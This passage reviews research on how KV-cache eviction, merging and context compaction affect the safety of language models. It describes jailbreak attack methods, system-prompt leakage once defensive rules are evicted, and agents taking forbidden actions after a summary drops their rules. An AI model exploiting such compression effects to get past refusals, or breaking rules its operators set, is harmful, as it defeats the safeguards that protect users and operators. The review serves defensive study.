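The server keeps the highest-scoring tokens up to a budget and deletes the rest. From then on, the softmax divides all the attention among the tokens that remain. Suppose the deleted tokens would have received a share ε of the attention at some later step. The full output would have been $(1-\varepsilon)\,o_{\text{kept}} + \varepsilon\,o_{\text{deleted}}$, where each o is the weighted average of the values in its group, so deletion causes an error of

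$$o_{\text{kept}} - o = \varepsilon\,(o_{\text{kept}} - o_{\text{deleted}})$$

This holds for one head in one layer. The server chooses which tokens to delete based on the attention they have already received, but ε depends on the attention they would receive later. A rule such as "Never name clients" may receive little attention until the model is about to write a name.

For example, suppose a server with a budget of four tokens receives the ten-token prompt "Never name clients. Sales rose sharply. Summarise this", where each full stop counts as a token. The server always keeps the last two tokens, which form the window, so it can keep two more. The attention figures are invented.

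| Position | Token | Average attention from the window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0.30 | Kept |
| 2 | name | 0.04 | Deleted |
| 3 | clients | 0.06 | Deleted |
| 4 | . | 0.03 | Deleted |
| 5 | Sales | 0.17 | Kept |
| 6 | rose | 0.14 | Deleted |
| 7 | sharply | 0.05 | Deleted |
| 8 | . | 0.03 | Deleted |
| 9, 10 | Summarise this | 0.18 together | Kept as the window |

The cache now holds "Never", "Sales", "Summarise" and "this". "Never" remains only because models give the first few tokens a lot of attention whatever they contain, an effect called an attention sink. The rule is gone, but the model processed "Summarise" while the whole rule was still available, so that token's keys and values in the upper layers may carry some information about the rule.

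### How the methods differ

Eviction methods differ in when they choose which tokens to delete and how widely each choice applies. *AnchorKV* and *Semantic Integrity Matters* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describe the main methods.

| Method | When it chooses | What it keeps | Where the choice applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Continuously | The first few tokens and the most recent ones | The same positions everywhere |
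| H2O | At each step of the answer | Tokens that have received the most attention so far | Each head separately |
| SnapKV | Once, after reading the prompt | Tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most | Each head separately |
| ChunkKV | Once, after reading the prompt | Whole runs of neighbouring tokens | Each layer |
| FastKV | Once, partway through the layers | A fraction of the tokens, scored at one chosen layer | All later layers |

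In the example, StreamingLLM with one protected opening token would keep "Never", the second full stop, "Summarise" and "this". ChunkKV with two-token chunks would keep "Never name", because that pair received slightly more attention than "Sales rose". H2O adds up the attention each token receives over time, which favours early tokens because more later tokens have attended to them.

When a method deletes tokens may matter for refusals, which often begin with the first word of the answer. SnapKV deletes tokens only after the model has read the whole prompt, so the full prompt still determines the first token of the answer. FastKV drops tokens partway through the layers, so the later layers never process them and even the first token can change.

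### Rules that disappear from the system prompt

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, measured the loss of a system-prompt rule under compression. Their system prompts combined a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions, with a directive adapted from the formatting tasks in IFEval. They compressed the system prompt before the user's question arrived, as an operator might do to reuse it for many users. They then either gave the model an ordinary task or simply asked it to reveal its instructions. They tested five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

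When the defence came first, the models generally kept following the directive under heavy compression but started to reveal it. The methods that preserved the directive well kept most of its tokens and deleted more of the defence. StreamingLLM and SnapKV showed this bias most strongly and were also the most likely to leak the prompt. Leakage fell again at the highest compression levels because the model no longer had the text to reveal. Testing only at an extreme setting could therefore make a system look safe when it leaks at a milder one.

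Reversing the order protected the defence better but made the models worse at following the directive. Deleting evenly from both parts is also not enough. K-Norm, which scores tokens by the size of their key vectors, showed little bias, but models using it still leaked, and the researchers conclude that it deleted the wrong tokens. They propose keeping a hand-picked list of keywords from being deleted, or modifying existing methods to delete more evenly from each instruction. Both reduced leakage and made the models only slightly worse at following the directive.

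The defence existed only in the prompt, so evicting its tokens removed the main thing stopping the model from revealing the instructions. The tendency to refuse dangerous requests is learned in training and stored in the model's weights, which eviction does not change. Eviction could still make refusals less likely by deleting the words that show a request is harmful.

### Safety compared with other abilities

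Liu and colleagues tested several basic abilities under eviction. Their main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, ChunkKV and PyramidKV, which varies the budget by layer. They kept between 90% and 10% of the tokens, and scores stayed fairly stable when they kept more than 40%. The table shows the average change across the five methods with 10% kept. The last row instead gives the range across the same methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

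| Ability | Test | Relative change with 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | MMLU | −0.6% |
| Commonsense, code and safety | CommonsenseQA, HumanEval and JailBreakV | Between −6.5% and −17.2% |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | −35.3% |
| Questions about documents | HotpotQA | Between −3.8% and −11.6% |

The score on JailBreakV, a collection of 28,000 jailbreak prompts, changed more than the score on world knowledge but less than half as much as the score on arithmetic. Whether the model became less safe is unclear, because Liu and colleagues describe the measure as the attack success rate, for which a lower number is better, but count a decrease as a loss of performance. Either the scores are really the share of attacks that failed, or the compressed model became harder to attack.

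In the arithmetic tests, deleting tokens also reduced accuracy more when the prompt was short. With 10% of tokens kept, accuracy fell from 79% to 51% when the prompt contained eight worked examples, but from 71% to 5% when it contained only one. Keeping a set percentage of tokens leaves very few from a short prompt, whereas keeping a set number may leave the whole prompt intact. Short safety tests can therefore exaggerate the damage if the operator sets a percentage, or hide it if the operator sets a number.

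Liu and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, makes a model more sensitive to eviction. This would be worrying for safety, but the evidence is doubtful. The arithmetic scores they report for the base model, such as 0.5122, correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, but not on GSM8K's 1,319 arithmetic questions. They therefore seem to have compared the chat model's arithmetic scores with the base model's programming scores.

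### Jailbreaks against FastKV

*AnchorKV* tests safety more directly. The researchers attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AdvBench requests using AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write fluent additions to harmful requests. They compared the full cache with a FastKV cache that kept 25% of the tokens. The table gives the mean attack success rate over ten random seeds.

| Model that wrote the attacks | Full cache | FastKV, 25% kept |
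|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.440 | 0.506 |
| Mistral-NeMo | 0.299 | 0.632 |

The Mistral attacks were less successful than the other set against the full cache but more successful against FastKV. Repeating the attacks with ten seeds makes the results depend less on chance differences in the attacker's wording, but it doesn't show whether the results hold for other requests. Still, the success rate of the Mistral attacks more than doubled under FastKV, and the results with and without compression barely overlapped across seeds.

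The researchers propose two explanations. One, "refusal-evidence dilution", is that the jailbreak's framing attracts so much attention that FastKV deletes the harmful words, leaving the later layers with too little evidence to refuse. For this to happen, the deletion must remove enough to prevent a refusal but leave enough for the model to fulfil the request. The main evidence is the larger effect of the Mistral attacks, because the researchers expect attacks that transfer between models to spread harmful content over more tokens.

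In "template-mode regression", FastKV deletes the specific content of the request but keeps generic verbs and phrases that ask for help. The model then responds with stock safety text, such as an irrelevant list of mental-health resources. It fails to respond properly, but it gives an attacker nothing useful.

*AnchorKV* may count this kind of failure as a successful attack, because it counts every answer without a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot" as a success. That could include a list of helplines.

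### Refusals without the usual phrases

In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how much this kind of scoring matters. They gave models 200 harmful requests after neutral filler text and kept either the whole cache or 30% of it. Their main eviction method kept the first four tokens and the end of the prompt, much like StreamingLLM. They scored the same answers with both a phrase list and the HarmBench classifier. The table shows how compressing the cache changed refusals, in percentage points.

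| Model and setting | Phrase list | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, no filler | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 512 tokens of filler | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 2,048 tokens of filler | −17.5 | +0.5 |
| Same, with SnapKV | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Same, with official HarmBench requests | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit weights, 2,048 tokens of filler | −57.0 | 0.0 |

Judged by a phrase list alone, Llama-3.2-3B would seem to have lost more than half its refusals, but the classifier found no harmful answers. A human annotator read 56 answers on which the two methods disagreed and sided with the classifier on 53. Most of these answers were refusals in unusual wording.

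By the phrase-list measure, eviction did not change the rate of apparent refusals on prompts without filler, but it lowered the rate by 17.5 percentage points on prompts with 2,048 tokens of filler. The drop was slightly larger (20 points) when the prompt had no system message, so it did not depend on deleting the operator's safety instructions. Protecting the first 64 tokens from eviction, instead of the first four, raised the rate from 80.5% to 87.5%, and protecting 128 did not raise it further.

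These results do not prove that eviction is harmless. On the official HarmBench requests, the classifier's refusal rate fell from 97.0% to 92.5%, or nine fewer refusals out of 200. This is weak evidence of a real safety problem, because the researchers compared many settings and a difference of this size would occasionally occur by chance. Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice maths questions stayed at 50%, but the questions came at the end of the prompt, which the method always kept, so this result is little evidence of how well the model uses earlier text.

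Because of the phrase-list problem, the jump from 0.299 to 0.632 in *AnchorKV* may overstate the increase in harmful answers. But the jump may also be mostly real, because Chen, Zhou and colleagues used plain requests and a different eviction method. Rescoring the saved answers with a harmfulness classifier would help settle the question.

### Penalising tokens that look harmful

AnchorKV changes FastKV's scoring using a direction called an "anchor". The researchers compute it from harmful and harmless prompts in the same way as Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, but they use each prompt's average key in one layer. The harmless prompts are rewritten versions of the harmful ones. For example, one asks for a script that patches vulnerabilities instead of one that exploits them.

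In a test of the anchor at layer 15 on 104 harmful and 104 harmless prompts, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.6% of the time. However, the test scored averages over whole prompts from the same source as the training examples, while the method has to score individual tokens in any text a user might send.

For each token t, the method measures how far its key points along the anchor, averaged over heads, and calls this $h_t$. Its new score is

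$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar{a}\,\max(h_t - \theta,\ 0)$$

where $a_t$ is FastKV's attention score, $\bar{a}$ is its average, θ is a threshold midway between typical harmful and harmless prompts, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0, the method is identical to FastKV. The table shows how λ affected attack success and the average score on LongBench, a set of 16 harmless long-context tasks.

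| λ | Attack success rate | LongBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

The full cache scored 49.23 on LongBench. Between λ = 1 and λ = 30, attack success stayed between 0.13 and 0.17, so an operator would not need to tune the penalty precisely. From λ = 100 upwards, a stronger penalty made the result worse, and at λ = 300 it was worse than with plain FastKV. The attack results come from a single seed, but the fall from 0.68 to 0.13 is too large to dismiss as noise.

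The published settings don't explain these results. To protect the main content of the prompt, AnchorKV doesn't penalize the first four tokens or the 30% of tokens with the highest attention scores. If FastKV keeps only 25% of the tokens, every token it selects by attention is exempt from the penalty. In a 100-token prompt with an eight-token window, for example, FastKV keeps the window and the 17 highest-scoring tokens from the other 92, and the exemption covers the top 28. The penalty can lower only the scores of tokens that FastKV would have deleted anyway, so λ has no effect.

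Because the results do change with λ, the researchers must have used a different setting, left out the exemption, or implemented it differently from the published formula. They write that the reversal at high λ motivated the safeguards, so they may have run these tests before adding them. Anyone using AnchorKV should check that its penalty changes which tokens stay in the cache.

### Whether the remedy fits the diagnosis

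AnchorKV penalizes tokens that look harmful, which makes them more likely to be deleted. Moderate penalties made attacks much less successful. Refusal-evidence dilution attributes successful attacks to the deletion of harmful-looking tokens, so if that explanation were complete, the penalties should have made attacks more successful.

Partial deletion may be worse than complete deletion, which could reconcile the two. A model that sees only part of a harmful request may have enough information to help but not enough to refuse. If it sees none of the request, it has nothing to help with. RobustKV, a 2024 defence that *AnchorKV* discusses, relies on this idea. In each head, it deletes the tokens that receive the least attention, typically the lowest 20%, because the harmful words in a jailbreak tend to be among them. An attacker who knows this can try to draw more attention to the harmful words,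 though that may make the jailbreak less effective.

The size of AnchorKV's effect also suggests that it does more than restore lost evidence. Restoring the evidence should bring attack success back to about the full-cache rate of 0.299, but AnchorKV reduced it to 0.13. The penalty may mostly remove generic help-seeking phrases, which would better fit the diagnosis of template-mode regression.

The researchers also use template-mode regression, a return to stock text, to explain why very strong penalties backfire. This explanation only partly fits the scoring, because stock text that includes "I cannot assist" would count as a refusal and lower the attack success rate. The rise to 0.78 must come from answers without such phrases, which could be harmless lists of resources, gibberish or real compliance.

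The researchers could test the dilution explanation by reversing the sign of the penalty, so that harmful-looking tokens are more likely to survive. If the model complies because it has lost the evidence of harm, the refusal rate should rise again. They could also record which words FastKV deletes from successful attacks. Tests with the safe questions in XSTest would show whether AnchorKV deletes words that ordinary users need.

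The attack prompts are also short, each made up of an AdvBench request and a fluent addition, whereas FastKV is designed for long contexts. If FastKV keeps 25% of a 60-token prompt, it retains 15 tokens, some of them in the protected window, so it is likely to delete words from the request itself. In a 100,000-token prompt that ends with a harmful request, a method that favours recent text could keep the whole request and still delete 75,000 tokens of earlier material. The text most at risk may be an operator's rule at the beginning or a passage in the middle that shows why the request is dangerous.

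## Merging cache entries, and why compression studies disagree about attacks

Merging frees a token's place in the cache, as deletion does, but adds some of the token's content to entries that stay. Only a few studies have examined how this affects safety. The most detailed one found that merging defeats some attacks and makes another far more successful.

### How CaM merges entries

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *CaM*, proposed the method that the safety research has used. CaM (short for cache merging) works on top of an eviction method, which chooses the tokens to remove. Suppose token i has to go and token j stays. Before deleting i, the server could change j's value to

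$$v_j' = v_j + \frac{a_i}{a_j}\,v_i$$

where the a's are attention weights. Since $a_j v_j' = a_j v_j + a_i v_i$, the attention output would stay the same.

The catch is that the ratio must also be right at later steps, when the weights will have changed. Zhang and colleagues observed that the average attention to a run of neighbouring tokens is steadier than the attention to any one of them. CaM therefore divides $v_i$ equally among m recent tokens, adding $v_i/m$ to each. At a later step this leaves an error of

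$$(\bar a - a_i)\,v_i$$

where $\bar a$ is the average attention to those m tokens. Deleting token i outright would leave an error of size $a_i v_i$, so merging is better whenever $\bar a$ is less than twice $a_i$. If the lost token would have received 2% of the attention and its neighbours receive 3% each, merging halves the error. If they receive 5% each, merging does more harm than deletion. To limit this risk, CaM merges with a probability equal to the token's accumulated attention divided by the neighbours' average (at most 1), and otherwise just deletes the token.

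The derivation leaves out the softmax, which redistributes a deleted token's attention among the tokens that remain. If the deleted tokens would have received a total share ε of the attention, even a merge with perfect ratios produces the correct output multiplied by 1/(1 − ε). At ε = 50%, the output vector is twice as large as it should be. CaM also discards the deleted token's key, so later tokens can't attend to it directly and can access its content only as part of the values it was merged into.

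Other methods combine similar entries into a weighted average. *SelKV* (2026) points out that a merged entry gets roughly the attention of one ordinary token, and that most methods don't compensate for this. If a ten-token rule is part of a 100-token text and every token gets equal attention, the rule gets 10% of the total. If the rule is merged into a single entry, it becomes one of 91 entries and gets 1.1%.

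CaM's results on ordinary tasks are mixed. In Agrawal and Mayer's benchmark of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it scored close to or above the full cache on questions about documents but about 35% lower on summaries. Their version compresses the cache only after every 32 generated tokens, so the cache stays nearly intact when the answer is short. It shrank the cache by a factor of at most 1.3 on two question sets, compared with up to 14 on summaries of government reports. The good scores on questions are therefore weak evidence that merging is harmless.

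### Attacks that fail against a compressed cache

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, attacked four small chat models from 2023 and 2024: Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B (which is built on Llama-2), Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They turned 50 AdvBench requests into four kinds of adversarial prompt:

- Optimized: a computer search adds a string of characters that makes the model likely to comply.
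- Nested: a language model rewords the request and embeds it in an innocent-looking task.
- Encoded: the request is in a cipher or another code.
- Examples: the prompt shows other harmful requests being fulfilled before it makes its own.

Ma and colleagues compressed the cache with SnapKV (eviction), CaM (merging) and KVQuant (rounding). GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 1 to 10, and an attack counted as successful only if it scored a 10, which meant a complete harmful answer. They used a model as the judge because matching refusal phrases had produced many false positives.

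The table shows attack success rates in percent for the first three kinds of prompt. The tight and loose budgets are 32 and 128 tokens for optimized prompts, 32 and 512 tokens for nested prompts, and 10% and 50% of the cache for encoded prompts. The encoded rows are for one simple cipher.

| Prompt | Model | Full cache | SnapKV, tight | SnapKV, loose | CaM, tight | CaM, loose | KVQuant, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
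| Optimized | Llama-2 | 54 | 16 | 32 | 32 | 16 | 36 |
| Optimized | Vicuna | 86 | 76 | 80 | 36 | 74 | 68 |
| Nested | Llama-2 | 27 | 0 | 22 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Nested | Vicuna | 82 | 32 | 82 | 20 | 78 | 78 |
| Nested | Mistral | 90 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 84 | 88 |
| Nested | Qwen2.5 | 78 | 24 | 68 | 8 | 78 | 0 |
| Encoded | Llama-2 | 42 | 40 | 50 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Encoded | Vicuna | 82 | 10 | 70 | 2 | 14 | 86 |
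| Encoded | Mistral | 54 | 22 | 32 | 34 | 40 | 42 |
| Encoded | Qwen2.5 | 92 | 22 | 78 | 28 | 78 | 6 |

With 50 prompts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and two such rates must differ by about 20 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing results prompt by prompt could detect smaller differences, but the paper gives only totals. The fall from 54% to 16% for optimized prompts on Llama-2, from 27 successes to 8, is well above that threshold. The rise from 42% to 50% for encoded prompts on the same model is a difference of only four prompts, so it could be chance. The 27% baseline for nested prompts can't come from 50 prompts, since every rate would then be a multiple of 2%.

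Most of the large drops in attack success occur at tight cache budgets. The success rate of nested prompts against Vicuna and Mistral returned to its full-cache level once SnapKV kept 512 tokens. Moderate compression is therefore unlikely to give much protection.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. One, which they call "malicious semantic eviction", is that the adversarial text draws attention away from the harmful words. SnapKV then deletes those words because they score low, and the model can no longer identify what to provide. As evidence, they plot the model's activations in two dimensions. Harmful requests lie close to harmless ones under SnapKV but are separate from them with the full cache. But the plot fits the opposite prediction just as well, because a model that can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones should refuse fewer harmful requests.

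Their other explanation, "gradient mismatch", applies to optimized prompts. The search improves its string by following the gradient of a loss computed with the full cache. Compression adds all-or-nothing choices about which tokens to keep, so a string that works on the full cache may fail on the compressed one. This is plausible, but their example is weak evidence for it. The loss fell from about 2.4 to 0.6, which they say typically guarantees success with a full cache, yet the model refused under SnapKV. But in their results, 46% of optimized attacks on Llama-2 failed even with the full cache. SnapKV also normally leaves the first word of the answer unaffected, so it is hard to see how it could have caused a refusal that starts there.

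A simpler possibility is that compression damaged the answers. A budget of 32 tokens holds a sentence or two, and a model can decode a cipher only if it reads nearly every letter. The judge scores both confused answers and refusals below 10, so either one counts as a failed attack.

Qwen2.5 with a 4-bit cache is probably an example. Ma and colleagues describe its low attack success rates as "near-perfect resilience", but Xu and colleagues found that Qwen's refusals start to collapse at 6 bits. A model that refuses less should be easier to attack, so its 4-bit answers were probably too broken for the judge to give them a 10. But the two teams used different quantizers, which may not have damaged the model equally.

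### Merging and prompts with harmful examples

The results for prompts with harmful examples look quite different. This table again gives attack success in percent.

| Cache | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| SnapKV, 128 to 1,024 tokens | 0 | 50 | 84 to 88 | 2 to 4 |
| KVQuant, 4 or 8 bits | 0 | 50 | 84 to 86 | 2 |
| CaM, 128 tokens | 20 | 52 | 84 | 2 |
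| CaM, 256 tokens | 24 | 74 | 88 | 4 |
| CaM, 512 tokens | 34 | 72 | 84 | 2 |
| CaM, 768 tokens | 20 | 66 | 80 | 2 |
| CaM, 896 tokens | 28 | 72 | 86 | 4 |
| CaM, 1,024 tokens | 20 | 70 | 84 | 2 |

The main result is that attack success on Llama-2 rises from 0% to 34%, the highest of six rates that average 24%. With 50 prompts, a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and a measured 34% with a true rate of 22% to 48%. The increase is real for these prompts, but the data can't show which budget is the most dangerous. Losing the safety instructions in Llama-2's system prompt probably didn't cause the increase, because SnapKV could delete them too and attack success under SnapKV stayed at zero.

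Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the first layers. In Llama-2, CaM added the values of many tokens to a few entries there, producing large vectors that mixed unrelated content. With merging only in the first layer, attacks succeeded on three prompts (6%), too few to distinguish from zero. With merging only in the first two layers, the success rate was 34%, as high as in any of the main tests. This is good evidence that merging in those two layers is enough to cause the failure. To find out whether merging in later layers is harmless, they would need to merge in every layer except the first two.

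Ma and colleagues also measured attention entropy, or how widely a head spreads its attention. In Llama-2, heads in the early layers focused more narrowly under CaM, apparently on the large merged entries, while heads in the deeper layers spread their attention more widely. Mistral's heads barely changed. Llama-2's activations for harmful requests also moved away from the refusal direction until they overlapped with those for harmless requests. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model had lost the internal signals that trigger refusal. They use much the same observation, that harmful requests come to resemble harmless ones, to explain both why attacks fail under SnapKV and why they succeed under CaM.

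*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* gives some support to the explanation for CaM. The trained compressor it studied caused a similar shift, and adding a refusal-related signal back to the compressed vectors restored safe behaviour. The researchers suspect that training a compressor only to preserve meaning does not protect the features behind refusal. CaM is not trained, but it could lose the same features by blending values.

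A more basic problem is that CaM nearly destroyed Llama-2's performance on ordinary tasks. These are the scores with a 1,024-token budget, along with those for Safe-CAM, the team's proposed fix.

| Model | Cache | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Full | 20.18 | 31.25 | 25.39 |
| Llama-2 | CaM | 0.88 | 2.00 | 3.39 |
| Llama-2 | Safe-CAM | 18.92 | 26.23 | 19.88 |
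| Vicuna | Full | 25.61 | 29.87 | 27.25 |
| Vicuna | CaM | 23.80 | 24.78 | 21.76 |
| Vicuna | Safe-CAM | 24.13 | 25.80 | 23.50 |
| Mistral | Full | 33.06 | 43.02 | 32.96 |
| Mistral | CaM | 27.33 | 34.83 | 24.33 |
| Mistral | Safe-CAM | 27.51 | 37.01 | 25.44 |

No operator would knowingly serve a model that scores 0.88 instead of 20.18. The model can't have been this badly damaged on every attack prompt, because the judge gave full marks for completeness to as many as 17 of its 50 answers. The attack prompts were probably much shorter than the documents. Even so, the lost refusals may be a symptom of general damage rather than a specific failure of safety training.

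It is also odd that Vicuna, which has the same architecture, lost only 7% to 20% on these tasks. The collapse may be due to something particular to Llama-2 or to how the team ran it, perhaps even a programming error. Agrawal and Mayer saw no such collapse in Llama-3.1 or Mistral, even on summaries.

Vicuna's results are therefore more worrying than the headline result. The model remained usable under CaM, but attack success rose from 50% to between 66% and 74% at five of the six budgets. Each increase is close to the smallest that 50 prompts can reliably detect. The consistency of the increases makes chance a less likely explanation, but they are weaker evidence than five independent experiments would be because all the tests used the same 50 prompts.

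### Safe-CAM

Safe-CAM makes each attention head less likely to merge the more it has merged already. If a head has made c merges, the new probability is

$$P = \frac{P_{\text{CaM}}}{1 + 0.1\,c}$$

The probability halves after 10 merges and falls to a tenth after 90. The rule applies in every layer but has the largest effect on heads that merge the most, which in Llama-2 are mainly in the first layers. Ma and colleagues report that the rule brought attack success on Llama-2 back to 0% for prompts with harmful examples. It also restored most of the model's performance on ordinary tasks and gave small improvements over CaM in Vicuna and Mistral.

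Safe-CAM deletes the tokens it doesn't merge, so it may work largely by replacing merging with eviction. If CaM would have merged all of 1,000 tokens, a head under Safe-CAM would merge only about 130 and delete the rest. SnapKV, which merges nothing, also had a 0% attack success rate on Llama-2 with these prompts. The comparison on ordinary tasks doesn't include SnapKV, so it doesn't show whether the remaining merges are worth having. The team reports no attack results for Safe-CAM on Vicuna, where they would be most informative.

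### The same mechanism, opposite conclusions

Ma and colleagues found that eviction usually made attacks less successful, whereas *AnchorKV* reports that it more than doubled the success of one set of attacks. Both papers explain their results by saying that adversarial text draws attention away from the harmful words, which the server then evicts from the cache. Ma and colleagues say the attack fails because the model has lost the request, while *AnchorKV* says the model fails to refuse because it has lost the evidence of harm.

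The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Ma and colleagues' SnapKV tests | *AnchorKV*'s FastKV tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Four 7-billion-parameter models, including Llama-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Amount kept | 32 to 1,024 tokens, or 10% to 50% | 25% of tokens |
| When tokens disappear | After the model has read the prompt | At layer 15, while it reads the prompt |
| Adversarial prompts | Optimized, nested, encoded, or with harmful examples | Fluent additions written by a trained model |
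| A successful attack | An answer that a model judge scores 10 out of 10 | Any answer without a stock refusal phrase |

The difference in scoring alone could reverse the result. Suppose 100 attacks on the full cache produce 30 harmful answers and 70 refusals. After eviction, they produce 15 harmful answers, 45 refusals and 40 answers that are garbled or irrelevant. Attack success would fall from 30% to 15% when scored by a strict judge, but rise from 30% to 55% when scored with a phrase list. Chen and colleagues showed that gaps of this size occur in practice, although most of the disputed answers in their study were refusals in unusual wording.

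The timing of eviction could also produce a real difference in behaviour, since only FastKV deletes tokens early enough to affect the first word of the answer. If an attack gets a model under SnapKV to begin its answer with "Sure", the model has to continue without the details of the request, and the answer may be useless. Under FastKV, whether the model refuses depends on the surviving tokens, although it may have detected the harm before the others were deleted. In *AnchorKV*'s tests, a direction computed at layer 12 already separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

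Results from other studies are also mixed. According to *AnchorKV*, 2024 work by the RobustKV team found that SnapKV at typical settings barely changed the success of optimized attacks. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' results for Vicuna but not with their results for Llama-2. Chen and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Gupta found that eviction made models less safe and that protecting the safety policy's tokens reduced the harm.

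The most informative experiment would test both SnapKV and FastKV on one model, with one saved set of attack prompts and one budget. Researchers would run each prompt with the harmful words always kept and again with them always deleted, holding the total number of tokens the same. They would sort the answers into refusals, usable harmful answers and everything else. If eviction changes answers by removing the evidence of harm, keeping the harmful words should turn harmful answers into refusals. If it changes them by removing what the attacker is asking for, keeping those words should turn useless answers into harmful ones. Both effects might occur, on different prompts or with different methods.

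### Attackers who know about the compression

Ma and colleagues optimized their attack strings against the full cache and designed none of their other prompts with compression in mind. We can therefore infer little from their results about an attacker who knows how the server compresses its cache and plans for it. Gradient mismatch is an obstacle only for someone who optimizes against a different system from the one they attack. An attacker with access to the compressed model could test variations on it directly, without gradients.

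This objection weakens the reassuring results more than the alarming ones. An informed attacker can always reuse an old prompt, so attacks can succeed at least as often as they do in a test with fixed prompts. Better preparation can only raise Vicuna's attack success rate further after CaM has increased it from 50% to about 70%, but it might undo the whole reduction from 54% to 16% that SnapKV produces in Llama-2.

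Research on other defences suggests this often happens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

More direct evidence comes from models that read images, where compression removes some of the tokens that represent a picture. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) found that compression often weakened image alterations designed for the uncompressed model, so tests with those alterations missed failures that a compression-aware attack could trigger. But *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) describes a pruning method that still helped when the attacker optimized against the complete pruning rule. Attacks succeeded at most 32%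 of the time, compared with up to 66% on the undefended model. Compression can therefore provide some real protection, but this method served as a defence, whereas SnapKV and CaM only aim to save memory. A fair test of SnapKV and CaM would give the attacker as many attempts against the compressed model as against the full one, and let each attempt build on the last.

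## Replacing old context with a summary

Unlike quantization, eviction and merging, compaction rewrites the text of the conversation. If the summary that replaces the old messages omits one of the user's rules, that rule is no longer in the agent's context.

### How compaction works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the usual trigger as

$$\ell(H) \ge \alpha\, L_{\max}$$

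where ℓ(H) is the length of the conversation in tokens, $L_{\max}$ is the size of the context window and α is a fraction that the operator or user chooses. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction*, a help page for the college's chat service, gives the example of a 128,000-token window and a setting of 75%, which triggers compaction at 96,000 tokens. Other services use a fixed number. The default in AWS's *Compaction*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud, is 150,000 tokens.

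Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version that runs in the developer's own program:

1. After each response, the program checks whether the conversation has passed the threshold.
2. If it has, the program adds a message asking the model for a summary.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The program replaces the entire message history with it.
5. The model continues from there.

In Anthropic's example, summarizing reduces a conversation of almost 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000. The default instructions are to record the task and any constraints on it, the current state of the work, discoveries, next steps, and any preferences or promises worth preserving.

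When harnesses, the programs that run agents, summarize old context, they normally keep the system prompt word for word. A newer option described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also keeps the latest turns. Neither practice preserves the wording of a rule that the user gave in an early message.

Many harnesses also clear old tool outputs without summarizing them. By default, Anthropic's version starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool outputs and replaces older ones with a placeholder. The user's messages stay intact. However, if an agent read its rules from a file, as the models in Gamage's study did, those rules are in a tool output and could be cleared.

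Compaction can erase a rule more thoroughly than eviction does. After eviction, the surviving cache entries may still carry traces of a deleted rule. After compaction, the server computes new entries from the summary, so a rule that the summary omits leaves no such traces. But the summary is ordinary text, which helps safety testing because a tester can read it and check whether the rule is there.

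### Violations after one compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested what happens when a summary replaces the context containing an agent's rules. Each scripted session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Harmless tasks followed, then a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the violation rates don't depend on a model's judgment.

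The study covered seven models, nine tasks and 1,323 sessions, with 27 sessions for each model in each condition. The table shows the percentage of sessions with a violation.

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
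| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

With no rule (first column), the agents took the forbidden action in only 47% of sessions, so a rise from 0% to 30% means that compaction undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect. Chen also suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek's rate was higher after compaction than with no rule. But the difference, 16 of 27 sessions compared with 10 of 27, could easily be chance.

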